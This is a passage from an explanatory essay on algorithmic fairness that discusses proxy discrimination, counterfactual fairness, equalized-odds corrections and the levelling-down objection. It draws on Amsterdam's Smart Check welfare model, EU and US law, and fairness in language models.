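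In the veterans' case, the Supreme Court relied mainly on intention. Massachusetts would have discriminated by sex only if it had adopted the preference "because of" its effect on women, not merely in spite of it. By that test, the postcode lender uses a proxy only if it chose postcodes to keep Black borrowers out. Hardly any machine-learning model would contain proxies, since few developers instruct a model to exclude a group. But if a university tries to admit more Black students by favouring applicants whose parents did not finish college, parental education could become a proxy for race, even though the policy is well meant. A July 2025 memorandum from the US Attorney General took roughly this position, though American law has not settled whether such an intention is enough.

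| Feature | Strong correlation | Predicts only through the trait | Past discrimination | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode, for race | Yes, if 80% is enough | No, if it also reflects income | Yes | Only if the lender wants to exclude Black people |
| Women's college, for sex | In one direction | Probably | Arguably | No, if the algorithm found it unprompted |
| Support group, for genes | Probably in one direction | Yes | No | No, if the algorithm found it unprompted |

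### Counterfactual fairness

An alternative to classifying features is to ask whether a particular person would have received the same prediction if their race had been different. According to *The But-For Theory of Anti-Discrimination Law*, the Supreme Court has made a similar question central to American discrimination law by asking whether people would have fared differently "but for" their protected status. *Counterfactual Fairness* (Kusner, Loftus and colleagues, 2017) turned the question into a test for algorithms.

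One of their examples is a car insurer. Aggressive drivers have more accidents and also tend to prefer red cars. Members of one race prefer red cars too, but they are no more aggressive than anyone else and have no more accidents. In a causal diagram, each arrow runs from a cause to its effect:

race → taste for red cars ← aggressiveness → accidents

The insurer can observe a driver's race and taste for red cars but not their aggressiveness. Suppose that taste equals aggressiveness, plus 2 if the driver belongs to the race in question, and that a driver of that race has a taste of 5. The test then has three steps.

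1. Infer the driver's background factors from what the insurer knows. Here aggressiveness is 5 − 2 = 3.
2. Change the driver's race in the model and leave aggressiveness at 3.
3. Recompute everything that depends on race. The driver's taste for red cars would have been 3.

An insurer that charges 100 for each point of taste charges this driver 500, which is unfair because it would have charged 300 if the driver had been of another race. A price based on aggressiveness would be the same in both cases. But the insurer needs to know the driver's race to infer aggressiveness. Deleting race from the data makes its prices less fair, because it can then no longer tell this driver from someone of another race with an aggressiveness of 5.

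In most cases the first step gives a range of likely values instead of a single one, so the general definition uses probabilities. Write A for the protected trait, X for the other recorded features, U for the background factors and Ŷ for the prediction. The prediction is counterfactually fair if, for someone with trait a and features x, and for every possible prediction y and alternative trait a′,

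P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a).

The arrow in A←a′ means setting the trait to a′ in the model.

The easiest way to pass is to use only things that the trait does not affect, which can rule out a great deal. In the earlier bank example, race affects savings, so the bank could not simply lend to people with savings. It could not even lend to exactly those who would repay, because race affects who would repay. Kusner and colleagues conclude that the conflict between equal error rates and predictive parity no longer matters, because the algorithm should aim at a version of the outcome that race does not affect. But the bank's losses, and the harm to borrowers who default, still depend on the actual outcome, which race does affect.

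Kusner and colleagues tested the idea on records of 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from entrance test scores and earlier grades. They believed that race and sex influenced all the scores, so none could be used directly. One of their methods estimates each score from race and sex alone, and keeps only the difference between the actual score and the estimate. A student whose earlier average was 3.4 in a group that averages 3.1 would count the same as one with 3.6 in a group that averages 3.3. This resembles Roemer's proposal to compare people only with others in the same circumstances.

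| Method | Typical error in predicted grade |
|---|---|
| All the data, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| Race and sex deleted | 0.894 |
| Differences from expected scores | 0.918 |
| Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |

The last method infers a hidden quality, "knowledge", on the assumption that it has the same distribution in every group. If poor schools have left some students knowing less, that assumption is false of what students know now. It might still be true of what they would have known with better schools, which a luck egalitarian could think more relevant to admissions. But a law school deciding who needs extra teaching would want to know the actual gap.

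Researchers cannot tell from data alone which causal model is right. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations would fit the same observations even if researchers could experiment on every variable, and they call the untestable parts conjectures. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) defends causal models for making explicit the assumptions behind intuitive ideas of fairness. This is an advantage over error rates, though a clearly stated assumption can still be wrong.

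### Permitted and forbidden routes

Under counterfactual fairness, every influence of race or sex is suspect, which can seem too strict. In the 1970s, for example, graduate programmes at Berkeley accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female ones. Within departments the gap disappeared, and some accepted women slightly more often than men. Women had applied more often to departments with many applicants for each place.

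A simplified version shows how this happens. Maths accepts 60% of applicants and English 30%, regardless of sex. If 80 of 100 men apply to maths and 80 of 100 women apply to English, the university accepts 54% of the men and 36% of the women. Sex could affect admission by two routes:

sex → admission

sex → department → admission

We can isolate the direct effect of sex on admission by imagining that everyone applies to maths and then changing the sex on each form. The chance of admission stays at 60%, so the whole gap in admission rates comes from the choice of department.

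The university still fails the original test because a woman who applied to English might have applied to maths if she had been a man, and her chance of admission would then have been 60% instead of 30%. *Path-specific* versions of the test count only the effects of sex that come through unacceptable routes. If the route through choice of department is acceptable, we imagine the woman as a man who still applied to English. Her chance is 30% either way, so the university passes.

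Whether that route is acceptable is a moral question that no calculation can answer. The university could say that applicants choose their own departments. A critic could reply that schools steer girls away from maths, and that the university decides how many places each department has. Formal equality of opportunity would probably allow the route, since each department judges its applicants only on their qualifications. Rawls's principle would count against it if upbringing explains who applies to maths. In practice, whoever builds the model decides, unless a court or regulator does. A developer who draws the diagram without consulting anyone therefore makes a moral judgment for the university.

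*What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (2022) explains that some causal definitions apply to groups instead of individuals. Kusner and colleagues warn that wrongs in opposite directions can then cancel out. If half the departments favoured men and the other half favoured women equally strongly, sex might have no effect on average, although many applicants would have grounds for complaint.

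### Whether one can change sex and leave the rest alone

*The Algorithmic Racial Proxy* argues that every definition of a racial proxy depends on an assumption about how race and the proxy are related. Causal diagrams assume *modularity*, meaning that each arrow stands for a separate mechanism that could be changed without affecting the others. *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?* (Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, 2020) argues that sex and race do not fit this assumption.

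Hu and Kohler-Hausmann begin with the relation between being Catholic and attending Sunday Mass, which they call *constitutive* because Mass is part of what Catholicism is, not a separate thing that it causes. If a diagram represented this relation as a modular arrow, it would imply that all Catholics could attend a synagogue on Saturdays instead while Catholicism otherwise stayed exactly as it is, which is absurd. Similarly, a water molecule consists of hydrogen and oxygen, which do not first exist as causes and then produce water as an effect.

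They think that sex, as a social category, is partly made up of social expectations. Society treats maths as a subject for men, and this expectation is part of what it means to be a man or a woman in that society. Anyone who draws a diagram with an arrow from sex to choice of department assumes that sex exists apart from such expectations. If it does not, it is unclear what it means to change an applicant's sex while holding her department fixed. Doing so also begs the question, because treating the department as separate from sex already assumes that favouring maths applicants is not a way of favouring men.

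Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also hold that sex discrimination is a distinctive wrong because of the social meaning of sex. If sex were only a bodily feature, refusing to hire women would be like refusing to hire people with size 8 feet. A method that removes the social meaning therefore removes what people object to.

The Catholic example is more convincing about Catholicism as a whole than about an individual Catholic. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that one could tell an employer that a candidate is Catholic but never goes to Mass, and see what the employer does. One can also ask how a particular woman would have fared as a man without imagining that maths has lost its associations for everyone. But this question is vague, because if she had grown up as a boy she would have had different teachers and friends, and it is unclear which of her qualities would have stayed the same. *The Use and Misuse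 of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that one first has to choose which imagined worlds to consider and what makes them close to the real one. Kusner and colleagues reply that an imagined change of race is shorthand for many smaller changes, each of which may be possible separately even if nobody could make them all together.

A constitutive view can also count too much as race. Hellman quotes Hu's claim that some correlations reveal "what it is to be Black". If having low wealth is part of being Black, any bank that considers savings seems to be using race, and unawareness is impossible. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann do not conclude that all such decisions are wrong. They hold that someone discriminates if they act on what it means to belong to a group in a way people judge wrongful. Their diagrams therefore cannot show whether an act is discrimination until people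 have argued about whether it is wrongful.

### Changing the signals, or the whole world

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Naftali Weinberger (2022) replies that causal analysis is still possible if it focuses on the *signals* of race or sex. An investigator does not have to imagine a Black applicant having been white from birth. The résumé experiment varied only the names, so any difference in callbacks was an effect of the names.

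An argument by Singh and Wodak (2024) supports this shift. Suppose an employer fires a man because he wrongly believes the man is Black. The employer's attitudes can explain the dismissal, but the man's actual race cannot. Singh and Wodak argue that the same explanation should apply when the employer is right about the man's race. If so, researchers can study much discrimination without first settling what race is.

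Hu and Kohler-Hausmann could answer that a name works as a signal only because of everything people associate with the group, so the experiment does not isolate race. That seems true, but the experiment is no less useful, because an employer who calls back fewer people with Black-sounding names treats them worse, whatever the names bring to mind.

Weinberger's reply is less helpful with the postcode lender. The lender's model doesn't use names, so changing them would have no effect and the lender would pass the test. An investigator who changed applicants' postcodes instead would find a large effect. But a postcode can signal income as well as race, so the investigator would still face the hard proxy problem of deciding which signal matters.

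Ludwig Bothmann and co-authors imagine changing the whole world instead of one person. In their *FiND* (fictitious and normatively desired) world, protected traits have no unjust effects, and they transform the real data to resemble data from that world. *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025) contrasts this approach with individual fairness as Dwork and colleagues proposed it, which compares people as they are now. The FiND approach gives equal treatment to people who would be equal in the better world. Its predictions are counterfactually fair, and it also aims at fairness between groups, which counterfactual fairness does not guarantee.

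In the earlier bank example, 400 Black applicants had savings, but 700 would have had them if not for past discrimination. A bank that adjusted its data to reflect this would predict a 90% chance of repayment for 300 more Black applicants and expect 270 of them to repay. If it could not tell which applicants without savings were safer, only about 180 of the 300 would repay. Because the predictions would be accurate only for a world without past discrimination, the bank would need another way to protect borrowers from loans they could not afford.

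The approach usefully makes explicit that the imagined world is a moral choice. It may also fit Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's view better than altering one person does, because they recommend asking how a group's social meaning would change if the features that constitute it changed. But someone still has to describe the better world. If people in it made different choices about work and family for reasons unrelated to injustice, equal savings might not be the right target.

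### What evidence can settle

Some of the disagreement about the postcode lender is factual. Repayment records can show whether postcode predicts repayment among people of the same race, housing records can help explain who lives in the South, and the lender's emails might reveal a wish to exclude Black borrowers. Experiments can show how changing an applicant's details affects a model's output.

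Hellman argues that people could agree on all this and still disagree about whether postcode is a proxy. Each account matches a way people use the word, and no fact shows that one use is correct. Hellman thinks people want to know whether the law or morality should treat a decision based on postcode as if it were based on race, and so demand an equally strong justification. The answer depends on what discrimination is and why some traits deserve protection.

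Hellman illustrates the first question with Jack, who must choose between Jane, who is white, and Jamal, who is Black. Jack sincerely rejects race as a reason, but he unconsciously sees Jamal as less qualified because of it and hires Jane. If discrimination depends on the reasons people act on, Jack did not discriminate by race. In that case, only the intentional account of proxies remains, and algorithms will rarely use proxies in that sense. If discrimination depends on what caused the decision, Jack did discriminate, and all the accounts remain possible. Even a precise measurement of Jack's unconscious bias would not show which definition to adopt.

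Hellman answers the moral question of why some traits deserve protection by arguing that treating people differently by race or sex is especially likely to demean them. A proxy therefore qualifies only if it carries a similar public meaning. Marking down graduates of Wellesley qualifies, since it expresses much the same thing as marking down women. Favouring applicants whose parents did not finish college does not, even if the university's aim is racial diversity. Postcode is a closer case, and qualifies mainly because people associate it with the history of redlining. Someone who shares Eidelson's concern with patterned inequality might rank these cases differently, because refusing loans across the South would do much to keep Black residents poorer, while marking down graduates of two small colleges would affect few women.

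Hellman's approach makes the dispute about social construction matter less in practice. If an employer refuses to hire wheelchair users, a court need not decide whether using a wheelchair is a proxy for disability or part of it, as long as the law treats both alike. But the dispute still matters for features that do not already count as proxies. A preference for maths graduates may not express contempt for women, so a court that accepted Hellman's account might allow it. A court that accepted Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's account would still have to ask whether the employer was selecting people for being men.

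## Whether correcting by group repairs unfairness or adds to it

Methods that adjust a trained model's predictions to equalize its error rates across groups often require a different standard for each group. For example, a court might set one risk threshold for Black defendants and another for white ones. This clearly treats people differently because of race, whereas it can be hard to say whether a lender that decides by postcode does. Supporters think such a correction removes an unfairness that the model would otherwise cause. Critics think that judging people by different standards because of their race is unfair, even when the aim is good.

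### The two-group example after correction

In the two-group example, the court flags everyone who scores 0.8, which is 500 people in A and 200 in B. This means it flags 80% of the reoffenders and 20% of the harmless people in A, compared with 50% of the reoffenders and 5.9% of the harmless people in B. The method of Hardt and colleagues uses lotteries to make both rates the same across the two groups.

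If the court releases some of A's high scorers at random, both of A's rates fall in proportion, so the share of reoffenders it flags stays four times the false positive rate. If it also flags some of B's low scorers at random, both of B's rates rise, and each extra point on the false positive rate adds about 0.53 points to the share of reoffenders flagged. Let x be the false positive rate that the groups will share. They meet where

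4x = 0.5 + 0.53 × (x − 0.059),

which gives x = 0.135. To get there, the court releases about 162 of A's 500 high scorers by lottery and flags about 65 of B's 800 low scorers by lottery.

| | A before | A after | B before | B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 20% | 13.5% | 5.9% | 13.5% |
| Share of reoffenders flagged | 80% | 54% | 50% | 54% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend | 80% | 80% | 80% | 65% |
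| Errors | 200 | 297 | 200 | 239 |

Total errors rise from 400 to about 536, mostly because about 130 of the people released in A reoffend. The correction is meant to protect harmless people, but it increases the number of them flagged from 140 to about 159, because the lottery releases 32 in A and flags another 52 in B.

The correction also doesn't give similar people similar chances. High scorers now have a 68% chance of being flagged in group A and a 100% chance in group B, while low scorers have no chance in A and an 8% chance in B. Small, Sokol and colleagues (2023) make the same criticism of randomized corrections to loan decisions in *Equalised Odds is not Equal Individual Odds*, where members of one group may be unable to get the odds that members of another have.

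Hardt and colleagues defend their approach mainly by its effect on incentives. When a model predicts poorly for a group, the burden of that uncertainty usually falls on its members. A fairness constraint shifts the burden to the decision-maker, who can reduce it by collecting better data. They tested their approach on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, imagining a lender that profits from borrowers with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. A single threshold for all races earned 99.3% of the highest possible profit. Equal opportunity, which needs separate thresholds but no lottery, earned 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and statistical parity 69.8%.

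That is a good argument about lenders, who lose money on their own mistakes, but a court does not bear the consequences of its mistakes in the same way. The burden of the correction falls on the harmless people it flags in B and on the victims of the people it releases. Even in the lending study, equalized odds made loans slightly harder to get for people in every group who would have repaid them. The researchers recommend the correction only when better data are no longer an option.

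*Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior* (2026) tries to equalize error rates without giving up predictive parity. It first equalizes the error rates by lottery, then changes the consequences of classification, assuming that people adjust their behaviour in response. This would be attractive if better prospects for everyone reduced reoffending, but if the consequences had to differ by group, it would raise the same objection as separate thresholds.

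### What the court could say to a low scorer

Suppose group A has long suffered discrimination and group B has not. Tom belongs to B, has a score of 0.2 and would not reoffend. The lottery selects him and the court detains him.

Loi, Herlitz and Heidari derive equalized odds from the view that only a person's later conduct can justify a flag. This view is the most favourable to the court, which can tell Tom that harmless people in A used to be more than three times as likely to be flagged as harmless people in B, and that all harmless people now face the same 13.5% risk. Tom can reply that the court knew his score, and that a harmless person in A with that score faced no risk of being flagged.

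The idea that fairness means equal concern, which Babic and Johnson King defend, favours Tom. Releasing only some of the people in A who score 0.8 makes sense only if the court is indifferent about whether to release them, so it treats a wrongful flag in A as four times as bad as a missed reoffender. By the same reasoning about the low scorers in B, it treats a wrongful flag there as only a quarter as bad as a missed reoffender. Relative to public safety, the court gives the freedom of a harmless person in A sixteen times the weight it gives Tom's.

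Accounts of wrongful discrimination disagree about whether flagging Tom is wrong. Hellman would probably not find the flag demeaning, since it does not express that people in B are inferior, and Moreau would not find that it subordinates B, which is already a powerful group. But neither account gives the court a reason to flag Tom. Eidelson requires the court to give proper weight to Tom's interests, and it is hard to see how detaining him to make two percentages match could do that. Choosing him by lottery also ignores everything he has done with his life, so it fails every version of the demand to treat people as individuals.

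A retributivist would add that losing a draw cannot make anyone deserve detention. A luck egalitarian would see Tom's detention as unchosen bad luck that the court itself arranged. A relational egalitarian would ask what reason an official could give Tom directly for detaining him. Concern about compounding injustice, or about inequality that follows race, gives the court a reason to detain fewer people in A, where jail may deepen a disadvantage that earlier wrongs created, but it gives no reason to detain Tom, because his detention helps no one in A.

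So most of the views that support correcting by group support only half of this correction, releasing people in A. That half at least benefits some people, though it has critics, including high scorers in B who pose the same risk but stay in jail.

### The levelling-down objection

Flagging Tom appears to be a case of levelling down, which means making some people worse off and nobody better off. Philosophers use such cases to object to the view that equality is good in itself, since that view implies that levelling down can be an improvement in at least one respect. Thomas Christiano and Will Braynen give the extreme example of a lifeboat that will sink unless one of its three passengers goes overboard. If equality were all that mattered, it would be better for all three to drown than for two to survive.

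Most egalitarians reply that they care about welfare as well, so they can call the drowning better for equality but far worse overall. Objectors deny that it is better even in one respect, because an outcome cannot be better in any way if it is better for nobody. That premise is open to doubt, since someone who believes in desert may think it good that a murderer goes to prison even if nobody benefits. The court does not need to settle this dispute, because even if equality has some value in itself, making two error rates match seems far too small a gain to justify jailing harmless people.

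Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, argue that levelling down is common in debiasing and that developers seldom notice it. Their main example is a system that predicts lung cancer and misses more cases among Black patients. Suppose it catches 90% of future cancers in white patients and 70% in Black patients. Doctors can raise the rate for Black patients to 80% by flagging more of them, though this leads to some unnecessary scans. If they cannot raise it further without an unacceptable loss of accuracy, the only way to close the gap is to lower the rate for white patients to 80%. The system then misses 100 more of every 1,000 white patients who will develop cancer, without helping any Black patients.

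Standard methods tend to close gaps partly by lowering the better-off group's rate, because they look for the most accurate model that satisfies a constraint. Changing the predictions the model is least sure of sacrifices the least accuracy, and both groups have some of these. Changing them in both directions therefore loses less accuracy than closing the gap only by raising the worse-off group. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory example from one widely used fairness toolkit on a standard income dataset, and a sample from another toolkit on credit data. Both toolkits raised the worse-off group's rate and lowered the better-off group's. They also cite image recognition research by Zietlow and colleagues, who found that most fairness methods narrowed the gap in recall, the share of true cases a model finds, while lowering average recall in every group. Developers often report only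 the gap, which hides such losses.

A loss to the better-off group is not levelling down if others could not gain without it. If a college with 100 places admits ten more women, it must admit ten fewer men, and the women gain the places the men lose. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept this, and limit the objection to losses that are not needed for anyone else to gain. The objection is therefore strongest in medicine, where diagnosing one patient correctly need not prevent a correct diagnosis for another, and weaker in hiring and admissions.

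They also accept that levelling down can sometimes serve a further purpose. In 2004, Benton County in Oregon stopped issuing marriage licences to anyone while the state's courts decided whether same-sex couples could marry, and many gay and lesbian residents saw this as support. Jackson, Mississippi, closed its public swimming pools to avoid desegregating them, which the US Supreme Court allowed in 1971. The city showed Black residents that it would rather have no pools than shared ones. Both governments took something from everyone, but only Jackson's insulted some of its residents, which supports the relational egalitarians. Lowering one group's accuracy with a toolkit is not usually a form of protest.

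### Minimum standards

As an alternative, Mittelstadt and colleagues propose *minimum rate constraints*, which require every group to reach some acceptable level but do not limit the gap between groups. Making a group's results worse therefore never helps to satisfy the constraint. In their test on the income data, more than 75% of people had the negative outcome, and a model without constraints gave far fewer positive decisions to women than to men. Ordinary statistical parity raised the women's rate of positive decisions and lowered the men's, while a minimum rate raised the women's rate by the same amount and left the men's unchanged. It was also possible to reach full equality without lowering the men's rate, but this reduced accuracy more.

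In the two-group example, the court could require a false positive rate of at most 13.5% in each group. It would then release 162 of group A's high scorers and leave its decisions about group B unchanged.

| | No correction | Equalized odds | Maximum false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, A and B | 20%, 5.9% | 13.5%, 13.5% | 13.5%, 5.9% |
| Share of flagged people who reoffend, A and B | 80%, 80% | 80%, 65% | 80%, 80% |
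| Harmless people flagged | 140 | 159 | 108 |
| Reoffenders missed | 260 | 377 | 390 |

This seems clearly better for defendants than equalized odds. It flags 51 fewer harmless people and lets Tom go home, and a flag still means the same thing in both groups.

But the court misses 13 more reoffenders than under equalized odds, and someone could set a minimum standard for catching reoffenders too. If the court had to flag at least 54% of the reoffenders in each group, it could meet both standards only by bringing back the lottery for B's low scorers. Detaining them would then serve a purpose, perhaps protecting people in B from crime by their neighbours. Whether this counts as levelling down depends on whether one looks only at defendants. It is still a poor reason to detain them, because the court normally releases people with a score of 0.2, having already judged that detaining them does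 more harm than good.

A minimum standard also leaves open where the minimum should be, and it allows any gap above it. That may satisfy someone who thinks everyone should have enough, but it will not satisfy someone who objects to racial inequality in who is jailed if harmless people in A still face more than twice the risk.

### Correction and affirmative action

Lippert-Rasmussen is more sympathetic to corrections after the fact. In his hiring example, making the committee's verdicts equally reliable for both sexes would require favouring men. Predictive parity therefore requires unequal treatment in that example, while equalized odds requires it in the court example. So a general objection to adjusting by group is not a reason to prefer one measure over the other.

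He concludes from this that a correction could serve fairness in principle even if scores then mean different things in different groups. He does not recommend that American judges adopt one, because preventing crime and keeping the courts legitimate also matter. His argument is more a reply to an objection against correction than a reason for it. Lippert-Rasmussen also finds Long's argument against equal false positive rates forceful, and suggests that fairness may concern individuals' chances rather than groups'. If so, the lottery is hard to defend, because it worsens Tom's chances without improving the chances of anyone in A.

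Hardt and colleagues compare their method to affirmative action, which usually means giving some preference to members of disadvantaged groups. The usual objection is that it selects less competent people. Chalson and Willoughby (2026), in *On Using Affirmative Action as a Tiebreaker*, argue that it need not. A selector can first find the candidates who, as far as anyone can tell, are equally competent and better than the rest, and then choose the disadvantaged candidates among them with no expected loss of competence.

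Chalson and Willoughby think such ties are more common than people assume, because measures of competence are crude. In 1958, the United States required its first astronauts to have a university degree and experience as a jet test pilot, which no woman could have at the time. Two of the seven men it chose had no degree, but the selectors accepted their experience as equivalent. Chalson and Willoughby also cite an Australian study in which poorer students got better first-year university grades than richer students with roughly the same school grades. A university that preferred a poorer applicant with slightly lower school grades could therefore expect better results.

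The Australian case corrects a measure that understates what poorer students can do, so it is not really a preference, and even someone who cares only about merit should welcome it. Breaking a tie is a preference, but one that sacrifices little. The court's lottery goes further than either, because the scores in the example are accurate for both groups and the correction flags Tom while releasing people four times as likely to reoffend.

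The tiebreaker does justify part of it. If the court had room to release 162 high scorers into a supervision programme, it could expect about 130 of them to reoffend whichever group they came from. Choosing them all from A would therefore be as safe for the public as choosing them at random. Chalson and Willoughby recognise that a high scorer in B could still object that a lottery among all 700 would be fairer. The objection has some force, particularly if the people released in A have not themselves suffered any injustice.

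### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried correcting by group on real welfare applicants. From 2019, the city developed a model, Smart Check, to select which benefit applications its investigators should examine. Journalists from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw obtained versions of the model and persuaded the city to run tests on its data. Their findings appear in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* and in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

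The city had reason to be careful because an earlier national scandal, in which officials wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, had brought down the Dutch government. Smart Check used 15 features, such as assets and previous benefits, and left out nationality, sex and age. It was a type of model whose predictions people can inspect. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases it investigated. Flagged applicants were not automatically rejected, but investigators could demand their bank statements or visit their homes.

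The city trained the model on about 3,400 past investigations and tested it on applications from 2021 and 2022, which staff reviewed without any consequences for the applicants. The original model produced the following results.

| | Non-Dutch | Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 17.7% | 13.7% |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% |
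| Flagged people whose applications were in order | 33.3% | 39.6% |

Dutch applicants fared worse under the model by the last measure, but non-Dutch applicants fared worse by the others. The city chose to equalize the second row, reasoning that groups should share the burden of needless investigations. This is an odd standard, because it includes people who could not have been investigated needlessly, since their applications did need investigating. The figures imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applications and 47% of the Dutch ones needed it. If the city had wrongly flagged exactly 14% of each group, a non-Dutch applicant whose application needed no investigation would still have had a 35% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch applicant in the same position.

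To correct the model, the city reweighted its training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, it gave less weight to people with non-Western nationalities and more to people with Western ones. It did the reverse among cases that had not deserved investigation. Most of the gap between these groups disappeared, but the difference in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants, which the city had not checked, grew.

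In 2023, the city used the model on nearly 1,600 new applications. (Lighthouse Reports gives the dates as June to August, but *Researchworthiness*, the model's official entry in the Algorithm Register, gives April to July.) The bias came back in the opposite direction, with the model now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. The model also led to more investigations than before, and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed one. In November 2023, the alderman in charge ended the pilot, after the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy.

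Investigations probably increased because the threshold was too low. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. Nobody has explained the reversed bias as convincingly, though some of it may be chance, since each group made up only part of 1,600 applications. Either way, a correction that works on old data may not work on new applicants, which is a problem for every philosophical view that supports such corrections.

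Amsterdam had also tested its caseworkers and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, so the model's failure does not show that they are fairer. When the city ended the pilot, it went back to relying on them. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, points out that this was also a decision. Lippert-Rasmussen's view that people and algorithms should meet the same standard supports his point.

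A council of benefit recipients and their advocates raised a different objection in 2022, telling the city that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent and that screening everyone by algorithm was disproportionate. Equal error rates would not have answered this objection. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate, asked why the city did not instead search for people who were entitled to benefits and had not applied. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won’t fix algorithmic discrimination*, the fairness researcher Hilde Weerts similarly suggests that governments might do better to prevent fraud, and warns against optimizing a model afterwards without addressing the causes of discrimination. De Zwart's proposal is easier to defend than any reweighting, because mistakes matter less when a flag leads to an offer of money.

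### The legal position

The law treats looking for bias separately from correcting it by group. Amsterdam could measure the bias only because it had records of nationality, although its model did not use them. Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023), in *Fair Enough?*, point out that developers often lack such data and that people are reluctant to give it. The European Union's 2024 AI Act lets developers process sensitive personal data to the extent "strictly necessary for the purpose of ensuring bias detection and correction".

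Even where processing the data is permitted, equality law governs whether a different threshold may be set for each race. In the EU, that law is spread over several directives. One from 2000 covers race and ethnic origin in employment, social protection, healthcare, education, and goods and services. Another from the same year covers religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, but only at work. The rules for the same correction could therefore differ between a welfare office and a company, or between race and age.

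American law is more restrictive about adjusting by group. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment tests, or to use different cutoffs, because of race or sex. An employer who applied Hardt and colleagues' method to such a test would be doing what the Act forbids. In 2023, the Supreme Court also ruled against race-conscious university admissions.

The 1991 Act also codified the rule that an employment practice with an unjustified unequal effect can be unlawful. In April 2025, the president ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing such rules. The order makes federal enforcement less likely, but the statute remains in force. Employers may still be liable both for a large gap between groups and for closing it in the most direct way.

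According to Mittelstadt and colleagues, American courts have repeatedly accepted levelling down as a remedy because they focus on equal treatment, while its status in EU law is more complicated. A developer who equalises a model's performance by making it worse for everyone may therefore be acting legally.

### What evidence could settle

The most useful evidence would show whether the scores are accurate for each group. Suppose that 150 of the 400 recorded reoffenders among A's high scorers were arrested only for things that police overlook in B. If the same standard applied to both groups, half of A's high scorers would count as reoffenders, compared with 80% of B's. The court would have been treating unequal risks as equal, and a higher threshold for A would correct that mistake. This correction could be consistent with nearly every view, including those that reject the lottery. Surveys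 of victims, or reviews by staff who do not know a person's group, could help find such errors.

Developers can show whether a correction levels down by reporting each group's rates before and after it, not only the gap between groups. They can also test whether the correction still works on new data, as Amsterdam did, though small groups limit what they can learn. Regoli and colleagues warn that the number of combinations grows quickly with each added trait. Five traits with two values each divide 1,600 applicants into 32 groups of 50 on average, which is too few to say much about a group such as young migrant mothers.

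The value of a correction also depends on other facts. If short stays in jail make people lose their homes and become more likely to offend, releasing some of A's high scorers may do less harm than we would infer from the 130 expected reoffenders. If the court could use better records to tell those 130 from the 32 who are harmless, it would not need a lottery to decide whom to release.

None of this would settle whether Tom has to accept an 8% risk of detention so that harmless people in both groups face the same risk on average. Anyone who thinks he does relies on the claim that equality between groups matters even when no member of either group benefits from it.

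## Fair representation and justified differences in language models

Tom's complaint is about a single decision that the court got right or wrong. A language model, which learns from huge amounts of text to produce more text, can also make decisions like that, for example by choosing which job applicants to interview. But people also use it to write stories, translate letters and answer questions about history, and the usual fairness measures fit these tasks poorly. We can't calculate a false positive rate for a story, because it involves neither a prediction nor a record of what happened. Statistical parity requires a target, but if people ask for pictures of chief executives, it is unclear whether half should show women or whether the share of women should match that among real chief executives in the user's country.

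Anthis, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Impossibility of Fair LLMs*, argue that no general-purpose language model can satisfy the technical definitions of fairness in all its uses. Deleting protected traits from text can destroy its meaning. In their example, Alice grew up in Portugal and so has an easy time on a trip to South America. If a developer deletes "Portugal", readers can no longer tell that she probably went to Brazil. Error rates describe a particular population, such as one county's defendants, and a general-purpose model has no such population. Users' needs also conflict, since a bank may want the model to ignore sex, while a doctor may need it to consider pregnancy.

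This is a good reason to distrust any certificate that a model is fair in general, but it doesn't rule out fairness in a particular use. When an employer uses a model to give a yes or no on each applicant, for example, the usual fairness measures apply again.

### Recognition and distribution

Some unfairness concerns how groups are recognized rather than how goods are distributed. Binns draws on the philosopher Charles Taylor's work on the recognition of cultures to suggest that a state with several official languages may have to represent them equally, even if no individual speaker can show a loss. Nancy Fraser and Axel Honneth debated whether such recognition is separate from the distribution of goods. Fraser held that justice requires both and that neither reduces to the other. Honneth held that disputes about distribution are ultimately about which traits and achievements a society values.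 If nurses earn little, Fraser could see two problems, low pay and low esteem, while Honneth would see the low pay as an expression of the low esteem.

Binns uses this distinction to classify many of the best-known examples of biased software, such as search results that stereotype a group. These are cases of *representational harm*, which comes from how a system depicts a group, whether or not anyone loses a job or a loan. Comparing the rates at which groups receive a benefit does not help here. Better aims might be to represent groups equally in a ranking, or to give due weight to different outlooks in software that moderates comments. Of the accounts of discrimination, Hellman's is closest to this concern, because it too depends on public meaning.

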